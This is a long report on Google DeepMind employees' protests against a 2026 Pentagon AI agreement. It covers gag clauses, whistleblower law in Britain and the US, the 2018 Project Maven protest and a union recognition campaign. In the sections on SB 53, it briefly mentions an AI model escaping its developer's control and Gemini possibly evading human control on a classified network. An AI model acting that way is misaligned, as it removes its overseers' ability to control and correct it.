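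### The non-disparagement clause

The October resignations led DeepMind staff in Britain to check their contracts, according to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). Some found that they had promised never to criticise Google, even after leaving. Wilkins writes that many had to sign the clause to get the job. Google has not disclosed how many people the clause covers. The reports concern Britain, and it is unclear whether Google's American contracts contain the same clause.

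Within two weeks of the BBC's report, Google removed the ban on criticism after employment from contracts for new staff, and an executive told UK employees that Google would not enforce the ban against people who had left. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* quotes a Google spokesperson as saying the company has "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility". Google left the older contracts unchanged, and staff asked it to amend those too. Steinhorn wrote on 1 December that the company was looking into it.

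The executive's promise has some legal value. Under a rule called promissory estoppel, English courts can hold a company to a clear promise not to enforce a contractual right if someone has relied on that promise. A former employee who criticised Google after the announcement would have a good argument against a lawsuit. But a company can sometimes withdraw such a promise with reasonable notice, and this one covers only people who have left. Current staff would get more protection from a signed amendment.

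Other AI companies gave up similar terms earlier. In May 2024, OpenAI released former employees from lifelong non-disparagement agreements after press reports that they could lose their shares if they refused to sign. Anthropic renounced such clauses in its severance agreements that July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025).

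Even without the executive's promise, Google might have struggled to enforce the clause. Under the Human Rights Act 1998, an English judge may not block publication before trial unless the company is likely to win. To recover substantial damages, Google would normally have to prove financial loss. A lawsuit would also draw more attention to the criticism. One DeepMind employee told the Post that if the clause is unenforceable, its purpose is "to basically intimidate people".

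Companies have ordinary reasons to ban criticism by former employees, since someone with a grudge can do unfair damage. British employers often include such a ban when they pay an employee to settle a dispute, and the employee usually has legal advice. But someone who accepts a lifelong ban to start a job cannot know what they may later want to criticise.

### Google's reporting channels

Google says employees can raise concerns through internal channels. Its public code of conduct forbids retaliation against anyone who reports a possible breach of the code, company policy or the law. The code has long ended with a call for staff to speak up if they see something they think isn't right.

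Outsiders know little about how these channels work. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that only fragments of Google DeepMind's whistleblowing policy were public, while OpenAI had published its policy in full (*Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency*). OpenAI did so in October 2024, after a dispute over non-disclosure agreements that seemed to require staff to ask permission before speaking to regulators, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* When the institute surveyed AI companies later in 2025, Google answered that its code was public and that "several internal policies" covered whistleblowing (*Indicator Whistleblowing policies*). Even a published policy doesn't prove that a channel works. *Call on AI companies: publish your whistleblowing policies*, an appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that none of the major AI companies published data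 on what happened to reports.

Turner complains mostly that senior people did not answer his messages, or that nothing came of them. A ban on retaliation does not help an employee whose managers ignore the concern. The code protects reports of breaches, so it is unclear whether it covers an employee who thinks a contract is wrong but accepts that it is lawful and within the rules.

### The dismissals of 2019 and 2024

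In November 2018, 20,000 Google employees walked out over the company's handling of sexual harassment allegations. The following April, two of the organisers, Meredith Whittaker and Claire Stapleton, said that Google had retaliated by damaging their careers, though it had not dismissed them. Stapleton, who had worked there for 12 years, wrote that after the walkout she was told she would be demoted. She hired a lawyer, and the company reversed the decision "at least on paper", The Verge Today reported. Google denied retaliating. Both women left later that year.

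Google fired four employees in November 2019 and another the next month. One of the four, Rebecca Rivers, had helped with a petition against selling services to US Customs and Border Protection, a cause similar to the one that started Turner's campaign. Google said the four had searched for or shared internal documents outside the scope of their jobs. The fifth, Kathryn Spiers, had written a browser notice informing colleagues of their right to organise, and Google said she had misused a security tool to display it.

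In December 2020, the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces US law on union organising, issued a complaint alleging that Google had unlawfully fired Spiers and Laurence Berland, one of the original four. The case reportedly ended in a private settlement, which would leave undecided whether the firings were lawful.

AI researchers are most likely to remember the departures from Google's own AI ethics team. A manager told Timnit Gebru to retract a paper criticising a technology behind some of Google's search results, according to Fortune's *Google AI research manager quits after two ousted* (2021). She left in December 2020. Gebru says Google fired her, while Google says it accepted her resignation. Google fired her co-author Margaret Mitchell in February 2021, accusing her of moving confidential files out of the company.

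The largest group of dismissals followed a protest against Nimbus. On 16 April 2024, employees occupied Google offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, including the office of Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud. Police arrested nine people. Google fired 28 employees the next day and more the following week, over 50 in all, The Verge Today reported. The company said they had obstructed colleagues' work, and that it had confirmed each of them personally took part in the disruption. The organisers said some had only watched or talked to the protesters. Some of those dismissed complained to the National Labor Relations Board, but the board does not appear to have published a ruling on their complaint.

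Google gave a reason other than the person's opinions for each of these dismissals, and an employer can reasonably object to a sit-in or the misuse of documents. No public report links a dismissal to the open letter of April 2026, despite its hundreds of signatures. Staff who sign letters therefore seem to run a much smaller risk than staff who occupy an office. But managers have a good deal of discretion under rules on document access, because engineers at a company as open as Google once was often read files from outside their own projects. An activist may reasonably fear that managers will look harder for a breach by someone they find troublesome.

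### The closing of internal forums

Laura Nolan, a former employee who resigned over Project Maven, said Google learned from the 2018 protest and began to crack down on internal communication. She said it closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, so it is now harder for staff to organise.

Google did not comment for that article, and its motives may have been mixed. When Pichai replaced the weekly all-staff meetings with monthly ones in November 2019, he said people had been leaking what was said there. Google may also have had commercial reasons if the network was the staff version of Google+, since it closed the public version that year because of low use and security flaws.

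Employees could still organise, as Turner's petition to Dean showed in February 2026. But the DeepMind researcher who spoke to Beatrice Nolan in May said some colleagues had not heard of the open letter, because Google had said nothing about the matter internally. Employees who cannot easily find others who share their concern have to risk speaking out alone.

### UK whistleblowing law

The main British protection for whistleblowers is in the Employment Rights Act 1996, which Parliament amended in 1998 to protect workers who make a "protected disclosure". An employment tribunal has to decide whether the worker disclosed the right kind of information, reasonably believed it, and disclosed it to a suitable person.

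The worker must disclose information, meaning facts specific enough to show something. "Google has lost its way" is an opinion. "Google's tests found that the model confused clinics with warehouses" is information. The worker must also reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show at least one of these:

- a crime
- a breach of a legal obligation
- a miscarriage of justice
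- a danger to someone's health or safety
- damage to the environment
- deliberate concealment of any of the above

Since April 2026, the act has also expressly listed sexual harassment. The wrong may be past, present or likely, and it may happen abroad or break another country's law. A worker who is mistaken keeps the protection if their belief was reasonable.

The conditions become stricter as workers disclose information more widely. A worker can go to the employer or a legal adviser without meeting further conditions. A worker can also go to a regulator or other body on a government list, but must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true and within that body's remit. The list has no regulator for the military use of AI.

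A worker who tells a journalist must meet stricter conditions to be protected. They must believe the information is substantially true and must not be acting for personal gain. Normally they must also have first raised the matter with the employer or a listed body, or have good reason to fear reprisals or the destruction of evidence. The tribunal then considers whether going to the press was reasonable in all the circumstances. The act relaxes some of these conditions for exceptionally serious wrongs.

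If the disclosure qualifies, dismissing someone for it is automatically unfair, even in the first week of a job, and compensation is uncapped. The employer also may not punish the worker in smaller ways, such as blocking a promotion. Courts have extended the protection to former workers, so it can cover people who speak only after resigning.

Under the act, a contract term is void to the extent that it would prevent a protected disclosure. Google's lifetime clause therefore cannot stop a former engineer from telling a suitable regulator about a concealed danger. The rest of the clause still applies, so someone who wants to say that the company has become immoral must rely mainly on Google's promise not to sue.

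### US and Californian law

Most American employees work "at will", so their employer can dismiss them for any reason that the law does not forbid. The First Amendment protects speech from the government but does not stop a private company from firing a critic. The US has no general whistleblower law for private employers, only laws on particular subjects. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, calls this gap severe for AI because the main federal laws on corporate fraud do not cover safety disclosures. Senators from both parties introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 to address the gap.

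Four existing laws are the most relevant to Google's staff.

| Law | What the report must concern | Who may receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Defence contractor whistleblower law | Lawbreaking, gross waste, gross mismanagement or abuse of authority connected with a Pentagon contract, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Members of Congress, inspectors general, Pentagon contract officials and company investigators, among others |
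| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Fraud against shareholders and certain other frauds | Federal agencies, Congress and supervisors |
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | A violation of law | Government bodies, supervisors and company investigators |
| SB 53, California's 2025 act on frontier AI | A catastrophic risk from an AI model, or a violation of the act | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers and certain colleagues |

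The last column does not include journalists. In 2011 a federal appeals court ruled that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act did not protect two auditors Boeing had fired for talking to a newspaper. British law, by contrast, can protect a disclosure to the press.

The defence contractor law fits the April agreement best, since it covers employees of companies that supply the Pentagon. However, it defines "abuse of authority" narrowly, as arbitrary conduct that is at odds with the Pentagon's mission or the successful performance of the contract. An air strike that the Pentagon wants is unlikely to meet that definition. The law also excludes much work for intelligence agencies, several of which, including the National Security Agency, are part of the Pentagon. It may not cover London staff either, because US courts usually presume that American laws do not apply abroad.

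SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to developers of the most powerful AI models. It bars them from punishing a "covered employee" for making a protected report, and from imposing contracts that prevent such reports. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

The law protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out most engineers. A risk is catastrophic under the law only if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapon, committing certain serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping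 its developer's or user's control.

The act excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". A Google safety engineer therefore could not rely on SB 53 when reporting that the Pentagon might lawfully use Gemini in a strike likely to kill hundreds. The engineer might be protected when reporting evidence that Gemini could evade human control on a classified network, the danger Turner raised in his appendix.

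California has two other laws that may protect employees who speak out. One voids non-disparagement terms to the extent that they stop employees from discussing unlawful acts in the workplace. The other bars employers from controlling their employees' political activities, though it is unclear how far that covers criticism of the employer's own contracts.

Federal labour law separately protects non-managers who act together over pay and working conditions, even without a union. This clearly covers a petition about overtime, but it is harder to say whether it covers one about a customer. Staff can argue that how their work is used is one of their working conditions, and Google can respond that choosing customers is a business decision.

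### Three employees under these laws

Suppose an engineer in London writes in a newspaper that a lawful Google contract is immoral because the company should not help any army choose targets, and relies only on published facts. The article reveals no crime or breach of a legal duty. The engineer could argue that air strikes endanger people's health and safety, since British whistleblowing law does not require the danger to be unlawful. But the article would still need to contain information tending to show that danger, and a moral argument based on well-known facts may not be enough. Unpublished test results would make a stronger case, but the engineer would also have to meet the stricter rules on disclosures to the press.

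Without whistleblower protection, the engineer would depend on ordinary unfair dismissal law, which currently requires two years' service. That requirement is due to fall to six months on 1 January 2027. Google would need a fair reason and would have to follow a fair procedure, but a deliberate breach of the non-disparagement clause might count as a fair reason. The Equality Act 2010 also protects serious philosophical beliefs, which can include pacifism. The Act would help an engineer dismissed for being a pacifist more than one dismissed for how they expressed that belief. An engineer in California would usually have even less protection.

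There is a case for leaving such objections unprotected. Engineers may disagree about whether it is immoral to supply an army or to leave a democracy poorly armed. If the law protected every conscientious attack on an employer's lawful business, companies would find it hard to require loyalty from anyone. But the April agreement makes the lack of protection unusually important. The agreement permits any lawful government purpose, so almost by definition, whistleblowing law mostly does not cover what the Pentagon does within its terms.

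Suppose an engineer in California is helping the Pentagon adjust Gemini's filters and sees unclassified emails suggesting that officials are searching Americans' private messages without the required court order. The engineer tells Google's investigators and the Pentagon's inspector general. California law protects that report if the engineer has reasonable cause to believe the searches are illegal, and so does the defence contractor law unless the intelligence exclusion applies. California also protects employees who refuse to take part in illegal activity. If the engineer took the emails straight to a newspaper instead, they would lose most of this protection.

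A colleague in London with the same emails could raise them with Google first, because a breach of American law counts under the British act. If Google did nothing, the act might then protect the colleague for going to the press. But such evidence is hard to find. Google probably cannot see how the Pentagon uses Gemini on classified networks, so most of its engineers will have suspicions but no information to disclose.

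**An engineer reveals classified facts.** If a Google engineer with a US security clearance told a journalist that Gemini ranked the targets for a strike that killed civilians, and that information was classified, the engineer could be prosecuted under the Espionage Act and face up to ten years in prison for each offence. US courts do not accept public interest as a defence. The defence contractor law gives no right to disclose classified information to people who are not authorised to receive it. The engineer could report this to an inspector general with cleared staff, but the public might never learn of Gemini's role.

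Speaking out is no easier under British law. Whistleblower protection does not cover a disclosure that is itself a crime, and the Official Secrets Act 1989 makes it a crime for government contractors to reveal many kinds of defence information. In 2002 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that the offences it considered under the act allow no public-interest defence.

Most DeepMind staff have no security clearance and know no military secrets, but one of them might leak unclassified terms of the April agreement. That would normally breach a duty of confidentiality rather than the criminal law. Whether the law protected the leaker would depend on what the terms showed. For example, a clause that gives Google no veto may alarm the people who built Gemini, but it is not evidence that anyone has broken the law.

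## The protests of 2018 and 2026 compared

The law gives little protection to employees who object to a lawful contract, so they mostly depend on their influence inside the company. In 2018 Google's employees had enough influence to end its work on a Pentagon programme. In 2026 employees objected to a much broader agreement, but Google signed it.

### Project Maven in 2018

In September 2017 Google signed an 18-month contract for Project Maven. Its software labelled people and objects in drone footage so that analysts could work through it faster. Google said the software flagged images for people to review and served only "non-offensive" purposes, but analysts could also use the labels to find targets.

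Google worked through ECS Federal, a Virginia contractor, which The Intercept (2018) described as a way of concealing Google's role. Staff began to hear about the project in late February 2018, and journalists reported it in March. Managers told employees it was worth only $9 million. Leaked emails suggested about $15 million, according to Engadget's *Google reportedly won’t renew its controversial military AI contract* (2018), and executives hoped the work would grow to $250 million a year and saw it as a way into larger military contracts.

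Employees wrote to Pichai: "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." They asked him to cancel the project and promise that Google would never build "warfare technology". Shane and Wakabayashi (2018) reported in *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* that more than 3,100 employees had signed the letter by early April, including dozens of senior engineers. By June, more than 4,000 had signed.

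About a dozen employees resigned. Gizmodo (2018) reported their departures in May and called them the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. Some thought people, not algorithms, should do work that could lead to a death. Others complained, as Mayrhofer would eight years later, that executives had become less open with staff. One left after realising they could no longer recommend Google in good faith.

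Google defended the contract at first. Diane Greene, then head of its cloud division, and other employees hosted sessions with speakers for and against it. The company also said it was supplying only open-source software, which the Pentagon could have used without Google's help. On 1 June, Greene told cloud staff that "there will be no follow-on to Maven", according to Bloomberg's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Her reported remark that the backlash had been bad for the company is the best evidence that the protest caused the decision.

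Staff had asked Pichai to cancel the contract, but Google let it run until March 2019. In its AI Principles, Google ruled out weapons but not other military work, so the protesters got less than they had demanded on both points.

### Who took over the work

Maven continued without Google but still used its technology for a while. In an early 2019 email to staff, obtained by The Intercept (2019), Kent Walker said that another company would take over the work and run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud service. He added that Google's internal ethics review had approved the new supplier.

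*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reviews the journalist Katrina Manson's history of Maven. Google's algorithms supported the programme's work in Afghanistan until Google's contract ended. Another company then maintained them until early 2020, when Apple bought that company and stopped its Maven work.

Larger suppliers also took on related work. Microsoft started in 2019 and Amazon in 2020, under contracts worth about $30 million and $20 million, according to Data Center Dynamics. Palantir built the platform that became the Maven Smart System, and one member of the Maven team told Manson that the programme had "brought Palantir back to life".

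The 2018 protest led Google to leave Project Maven, but the project continued. The protest largely achieved the goal of employees who wanted no part in drone warfare, but it did not keep AI out of drone warfare, as others had wanted.

One member of the Maven team later argued that the protest had led to deaths. He wrote that the ten civilians killed in the Kabul drone strike of August 2021 would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed the programme. But Maven spread to more than 60 sites in 2018, the year of the protest, and more than half of its early detections were wrong. Nobody can show that two more years of Google's help would have put reliable software on that drone. Still, a protest against military AI can harm some people as well as help others, and both effects are hard to measure.

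### The letters and resignations of 2026

In 2026 employees began protesting two months before Google signed. In late February staff at Google and OpenAI published a joint letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking their leaders to keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. Current and former employees could sign by name or anonymously after the organisers had verified them.

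On 27 February the letter had 176 signatures from Google and 47 from OpenAI, according to Lee (2026). The total later reached almost 1,000, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. About 800 of them were from Google, according to The Next Web. A separate letter to Jeff Dean had more than 100 signatures when The New York Times reported on it. This seems to be the petition for which Turner eventually gathered about 250 signatures.

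Employees demanded more in the April letter, asking Pichai to refuse all classified work. The letter had more than 600 signatures on 27 April, the day Google signed the agreement. L'Orient Today reported that the signatories came from DeepMind, Google Cloud and other divisions, and included more than 20 directors and vice presidents. About a third withheld their names for fear of retaliation. Liguori signed openly and told Bloomberg that supplying AI agents on such broad terms was "like giving away a very powerful tool" while giving up control over its use.

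A week later, a DeepMind researcher told Beatrice Nolan that the letter had about 1,000 signatures. That figure rests on one anonymous source. Many people probably signed both the February and April letters, so adding the totals would count them twice.

| | 2018 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of contract | One project, labelling objects in drone video | Gemini on classified networks, for any lawful government purpose |
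| Stage at which staff protested | After Google had signed, with months of work left | Mostly before Google signed |
| Signatures on the main letter | More than 4,000 | More than 600 at the signing, and about 1,000 a week later |
| Share of staff | 5% to 6% | 0.3% at the signing, and about 0.5% a week later |
| Resignations | About a dozen, before Google's decision | Four named people, all after the signing, and others without a public total |
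| Company response | Defended the work, held debates, then gave way | Did not announce the agreement to staff, then said it was proud of such work |
| Result | Google did not renew the contract, and published its AI Principles | The agreement remains in force |

The shares are approximate. In 2018, Pulse Nigeria's *Thousands of Google employees asked CEO Sundar Pichai to stop providing AI* put Alphabet's workforce at 70,000, which makes 4,000 signatures 5.7% of the staff. Alphabet's own accounts listed about 80,000 employees at the end of 2017, which lowers the share to 5%. For 2026, the table uses Lee's mid-2025 figure of 187,000. By either of the earlier counts, an employee was roughly ten times as likely to sign in 2018 as in 2026.

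### Why fewer people signed

Alphabet more than doubled its staff between the two protests, so 1,000 signatures represented a smaller share of employees in 2026 than they would have in 2018. The number of signatures fell even though the staff grew. At the 2018 signing rate, the April 2026 letter would have had about 10,000 signatures.

Timing may explain part of the gap. The Maven letter circulated for weeks while Google was still deciding whether to renew. Google signed the April agreement on the day Pichai received the letter opposing it, so anyone who added their name later could no longer prevent the agreement. The letter's broad demand may also have put some people off. Turner signed despite thinking it went too far, and others with the same doubt may have declined. However, only about 800 people from Google signed the narrower February letter, so a more moderate demand would probably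 not have brought in thousands more.

Laura Nolan, who resigned over Maven, blames the job market. She said layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened employees' position, and that companies wanted to move money into AI, which they thought might replace engineers. The anonymous DeepMind researcher made a similar point about automation and shrinking teams. Engineers who doubt they could find another job have a reason to avoid conflict with their employer.

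This explanation fits ordinary engineers better than leading AI researchers such as Turner, whom OpenAI's safety team approached, and Dean, who left to found a company. The evidence is also thin, consisting mainly of two people's impressions. Nobody has published a breakdown of signatories by job or seniority, which might show whether the people with the weakest prospects were the ones who stayed silent.

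There is better evidence that organising had become harder. Google had closed many of the internal forums that staff used in 2018, and some employees did not know that the April letter existed. Managers debated Maven with staff for weeks in 2018, so many employees must have heard about it, whereas Google did not tell its staff about the 2026 negotiations or agreement. Turner still collected his 250 signatures within a day or two, but he did so among AI researchers who shared a discussion channel, which is much easier than reaching 187,000 people across the company.

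### Why Google signed anyway

Google might have signed in 2026 even if 10,000 people had objected. Dropping Maven in 2018 risked only money and future business, but this time Google had just seen the Pentagon punish Anthropic for refusing similar terms. Google knew Anthropic's position well because it was both competing with the company and investing up to $40 billion in it, The Next Web reports.

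The change in Google's terms also points to government pressure. In mid-April Google was reportedly asking for firm limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Two weeks later it accepted the wording "should not" and gave up any veto. If Google had wanted loose terms from the start, it would have had little reason to ask for stricter ones, although it could have asked mainly to reassure its staff.

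But Google wanted military business before this pressure began. It won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract in December 2022 and dropped its pledge against weapons in February 2025, a year before the ultimatum to Anthropic. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched its AI platform, GenAI.mil, with Gemini. By March 2026 Google was supplying AI agents for the department's three million personnel to use on unclassified work. Refusing the April agreement could have put all of this business at risk, whereas when Google gave up Maven in 2018, it lost one small contract and some hopes of larger ones.

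Google could also say in 2026 that its competitors had already signed. OpenAI and xAI had accepted similar terms, and Amazon and Microsoft, which had taken over parts of Maven, were among the eight companies with agreements by 1 May. Employees had already rejected this argument in their 2018 letter, quoted in Engadget's *Google employees petition CEO to drop out of Pentagon AI project*, writing that Microsoft's and Amazon's participation did not make the work "any less risky for Google". Google gave up Maven that year even though other companies were willing to do the work.

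The competitors' agreements probably also helped Google by diverting public anger. OpenAI signed first and drew most of the anger, including a customer boycott of ChatGPT. Google's agreement two months later drew much less attention, even though legal experts thought its terms were weaker. The researcher who spoke to Beatrice Nolan suspected Google was hoping people had moved on.

Google's leaders appear to have wanted military work in 2018, which counts against another possible explanation, that they changed their minds about it. Before Google had the Maven contract, Fei-Fei Li, then chief AI scientist at Google Cloud, wrote in an internal email that it was "so exciting that we're close to getting MAVEN", according to SiliconANGLE (2018), which reported on the leaked emails. In 2018 Greene's division was also pursuing a much larger Pentagon cloud contract. When Walker confirmed Google's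 withdrawal from Maven in 2019, he also told staff that the company was still exploring military work, including cybersecurity and training.

Hassabis and Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, may have changed their views on military AI. Hassabis sold DeepMind on condition that nobody used its technology for military purposes, but now says Google must work with governments. In an interview that Turner quotes, Geoffrey Hinton said Brin used to dislike military uses of AI. Turner has the impression that Brin now supports the agreement, but gives no evidence for this. On the whole, the people running Google's cloud business wanted Pentagon contracts in both years, but in 2018 the staff protests did them more harm than one contract was worth.

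The best-supported explanations are that Google signed on such terms because of government pressure and the amount of business at stake, and that so few people signed the letter because of the obstacles to organising. Two protests are too few to test either explanation properly, and Google has never said that it signed for these reasons.

### Many signatures or a few people who are hard to replace

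Staff can put pressure on a company in two main ways. Thousands of signatures damage its reputation and show managers that many people may lose enthusiasm for their work or leave. A few researchers who would be very hard to replace can threaten the product. Turner chose the second approach and concentrated his campaign on Dean.

Google gave way on Maven after 4,000 people signed a petition, which seems to support the use of large petitions. But the signers included dozens of senior engineers, and a dozen people had resigned. Greene blamed the backlash as a whole, so the case cannot show whether Google was more worried about the number of signers or about the senior engineers and the people who resigned.

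Turner thought a group's threat to resign would fail under pressure. He imagined Google offering its more senior employees bonuses of $15 million each to stay. If a few accepted, the rest would start to doubt one another, conclude that leaving alone would achieve nothing, and stay too. Google could easily afford the $150 million that ten bonuses would cost. One person who had already decided to leave would not have to rely on others to do the same.

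But the plan depended on one person, Dean, being willing to act. He signed the court brief supporting Anthropic and stayed at Google when it signed with the Pentagon. Nobody outside the company knows whether he threatened to resign, so Turner's theory never had a clear test. Pichai's repeated efforts in August to keep Dean show that Google valued him highly, but not that it would have risked its relations with the government for him.

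The two methods can also support each other. Turner gathered his 250 signatures mainly to show Dean that colleagues would back him, and a senior person is more likely to take a risk with that support. Large numbers also protect signers, because Google would find it much harder to punish 4,000 employees than 40. More than 20 directors and vice presidents signed the April letter, but there was no sign that any group of them had agreed to leave together.

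### Why Pentagon officials distrusted Google

Two people familiar with the talks told The New York Times in March 2026 that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven after the staff protest. A former official said the court brief that Dean signed then added to these worries.

Eight years later, the Maven protest was still making Google a less attractive supplier. Turner believes the brief helped to stall the negotiations, but it is unclear how long any delay lasted or whether other disagreements mattered more. The two sides did reach an agreement in April.

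The officials' distrust may even have made the final terms worse for the protesters. A customer who has seen employees disrupt one contract may fear that the supplier will back out of the next. It then has good reason to insist that the supplier give up any veto, and to sign up several other suppliers as well. The supplier, in turn, has to prove that it is reliable. There is no public evidence that the Pentagon wrote these clauses with Maven in mind, and it made the same general demand of every AI company.

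### Whether resignations change policy

In 2018, employees resigned before Google made its decision, which came about two weeks after Gizmodo reported the resignations. The resignations followed months of protest, so they were probably only part of the pressure on Google. In 2026, everyone known to have resigned over the April agreement left after Google had signed it, so their departures could not have prevented it. Some had warned Google in advance, however. Turner says messages in DeepMind's discussion channel had given people a way to hint that they would leave.

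In a comparable case with a more visible result, Caitlin Kalinowski, who worked on robotics at OpenAI, resigned after the company announced its Pentagon agreement. She wrote that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got", according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal*. She supported the use of AI in national security and objected mainly to how the company had made its decision.

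OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate parts of it. Beatrice Nolan attributes this to the whole backlash, which included staff dissent, the customer boycott and a resignation. A company may therefore reopen an agreement even after signing it if customers join the protest. Google's employees had no comparable support from customers. Many of Google's products are also harder to give up than a chatbot, which users can replace with a competitor's in a few minutes.

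There is no public sign that the resignations at Google have changed the Pentagon agreement. According to 王, Google defended its existing procedures for reviewing such contracts when the BBC reported the October departures.

In 2018 the protesters knew that the Maven contract would end in March 2019, so they could campaign against its renewal. Google has not disclosed when the April agreement expires, and its employees may not learn of a renewal until after the company signs it.

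## The union campaign and what it could win

Google staff had signed letters and resigned without changing the April agreement. Some of those who objected also tried to form a trade union that Google would be legally required to negotiate with. Kirsch had argued that trust in senior people cannot replace formal governance, and a recognised union would be a formal structure that staff controlled. Liguori took part in the union effort before she resigned, according to Steinhorn, and believes AI regulation cannot succeed unless the people who build AI have the power to speak.

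### From a members' vote to a legal application

Union organising at Google in Britain began with ordinary workplace complaints. Unite's *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched* cites the mass layoffs of 2023, repeated reorganisations, and concerns about pay and performance reviews. Unite, a large general union, ran the campaign with the technology branch of the Communication Workers Union (CWU). The Central Arbitration Committee's *CAC Outcome*, a notice from November 2025, records an application by the two unions concerning Google UK.

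WIRED traced the DeepMind campaign to a different cause, Google's decision in February 2025 to drop its pledge on weapons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026). On 5 May 2026, a week after the Pentagon agreement became public, Nolan's *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (2026) reported that 98% of CWU members at DeepMind had voted to seek recognition. Recognition means that an employer accepts a union as the negotiator for a group of workers.

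The union did not ask the rest of the staff to vote, and its announcement gives the percentage but not the number of voters. Headlines that DeepMind's workers had voted to unionise were therefore overstated. Google made the same objection, telling Nolan there had been "no vote to unionize".

The organisers had four main demands, which Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* lists:

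- an end to the use of Google's AI by Israel and the US military
- the return of the old commitment not to build AI for weapons or certain kinds of surveillance
- an independent body to oversee ethics
- an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds

One DeepMind employee told Computer Weekly that leaders had repeatedly described the work as having only administrative uses, but that even administrative help would make killing in Gaza cheaper and faster. Another researcher told Nolan that staff wanted a seat wherever Google makes such decisions, from its ethics reviews to Alphabet's board.

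The unions' letter gave Google ten working days to reply. On 19 May Google refused voluntary recognition but offered talks through Acas, Britain's state-backed conciliation service (CWU, *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks*, 2026). Google said it had declined "to bargain collectively on pay, hours and holiday", a description of the request that left out the military contracts (Muvija M, *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body*, 2026).

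The talks failed. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, told WIRED that managers had sent human resources staff, who treated the matter as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Tom Hewett, a Google DeepMind spokesperson, said the company had listened and acted in good faith from the outset. Both accounts could be accurate, since companies normally send labour relations staff to such talks, but those staff have no power to cancel a Pentagon contract.

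On 12 November the two unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, which can require an employer to recognise a union. They have asked for a ballot, but there is no report that the committee has ordered one. WIRED, which saw the application, gave no date for a decision, and the organisers told colleagues they expected a vote in the coming months.

Another union, Prospect, which represents many professional staff, is recruiting at Google. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 2 November Google agreed to let Prospect hold sessions in its British offices. Three days earlier, a new law had given unions a right to enter workplaces. Prospect wants enough members to seek recognition and a say over pay, flexible working and how Google introduces AI. The agreement gives it only access to staff. If Google recognised Prospect for the same employees before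 the committee accepted the other unions' application, the committee would normally have to reject that application. There is no sign that Google plans to do this.

### Whether the group is 1,000 or 1,200 people

The law measures a union's support within a "bargaining unit", the group of workers it wants to represent, so the size of that group matters. Nolan put it at around 1,000, and the CWU put it at over 1,000. WIRED wrote of roughly 1,000 people in product-focused roles. Steinhorn wrote that the union would negotiate for 1,200 employees, but also gave 1,200 as the size of the whole London office.

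The most likely explanation is that about 1,200 people work in the office and about 1,000 of them are in jobs the application covers. WIRED's figure is better for the bargaining unit because its reporter had seen the application. But Steinhorn spoke to two organisers, who may be counting people WIRED's description leaves out.

Google has to supply the official number of people in the proposed unit. Under current rules, an employer has five working days to give the committee a list of everyone who was in the unit on the day the application arrived. For an application made on 12 November, the list would have been due about a week later.

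The two sides may still disagree about who belongs in the bargaining unit. The CWU's technology branch had such a dispute over British staff of the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia. The parties could not agree on whether the unit should include managers, so the committee scheduled a hearing for 29 October, according to Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026). At DeepMind, the difficult cases might be senior researchers who also lead teams.

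### How statutory recognition works

The Employment Rights Act 2025 made recognition easier to win from 6 April 2026, and further changes followed in October. The Central Arbitration Committee's *Statutory Recognition*, a guide to applications received from 30 October, covers the DeepMind case. The procedure has these main steps:

1. **Request.** The union writes to the employer and names the group it wants to represent. The employer has ten working days to answer. If it offers to negotiate, the two sides have 20 working days, or longer if they agree, according to Ashfords' *A guide to trade union reforms under Employment Rights Act 2025*.
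2. **Application.** If the talks fail, the union applies to the committee, which appoints a panel of three. One member has experience of representing employers and another of representing workers.
3. **Acceptance.** The panel checks that the application meets the legal conditions. At least 10% of the group must belong to the union, as A&O Shearman's *Lowering the bar* explains. Ministers can lower that share to as little as 2%, but only by making separate regulations.
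4. **Access.** The union has five working days to ask for access to the staff, and the two sides then have 15 working days to agree terms, according to Hill Dickinson's *Trade unions*. A revised code of practice entitles the union to a meeting of at least 45 minutes every five working days, DLA Piper's *Employment Rights Act preparing for change* adds.
5. **Bargaining unit.** The union and the employer try to agree on who belongs in the group. If they cannot, the panel decides.
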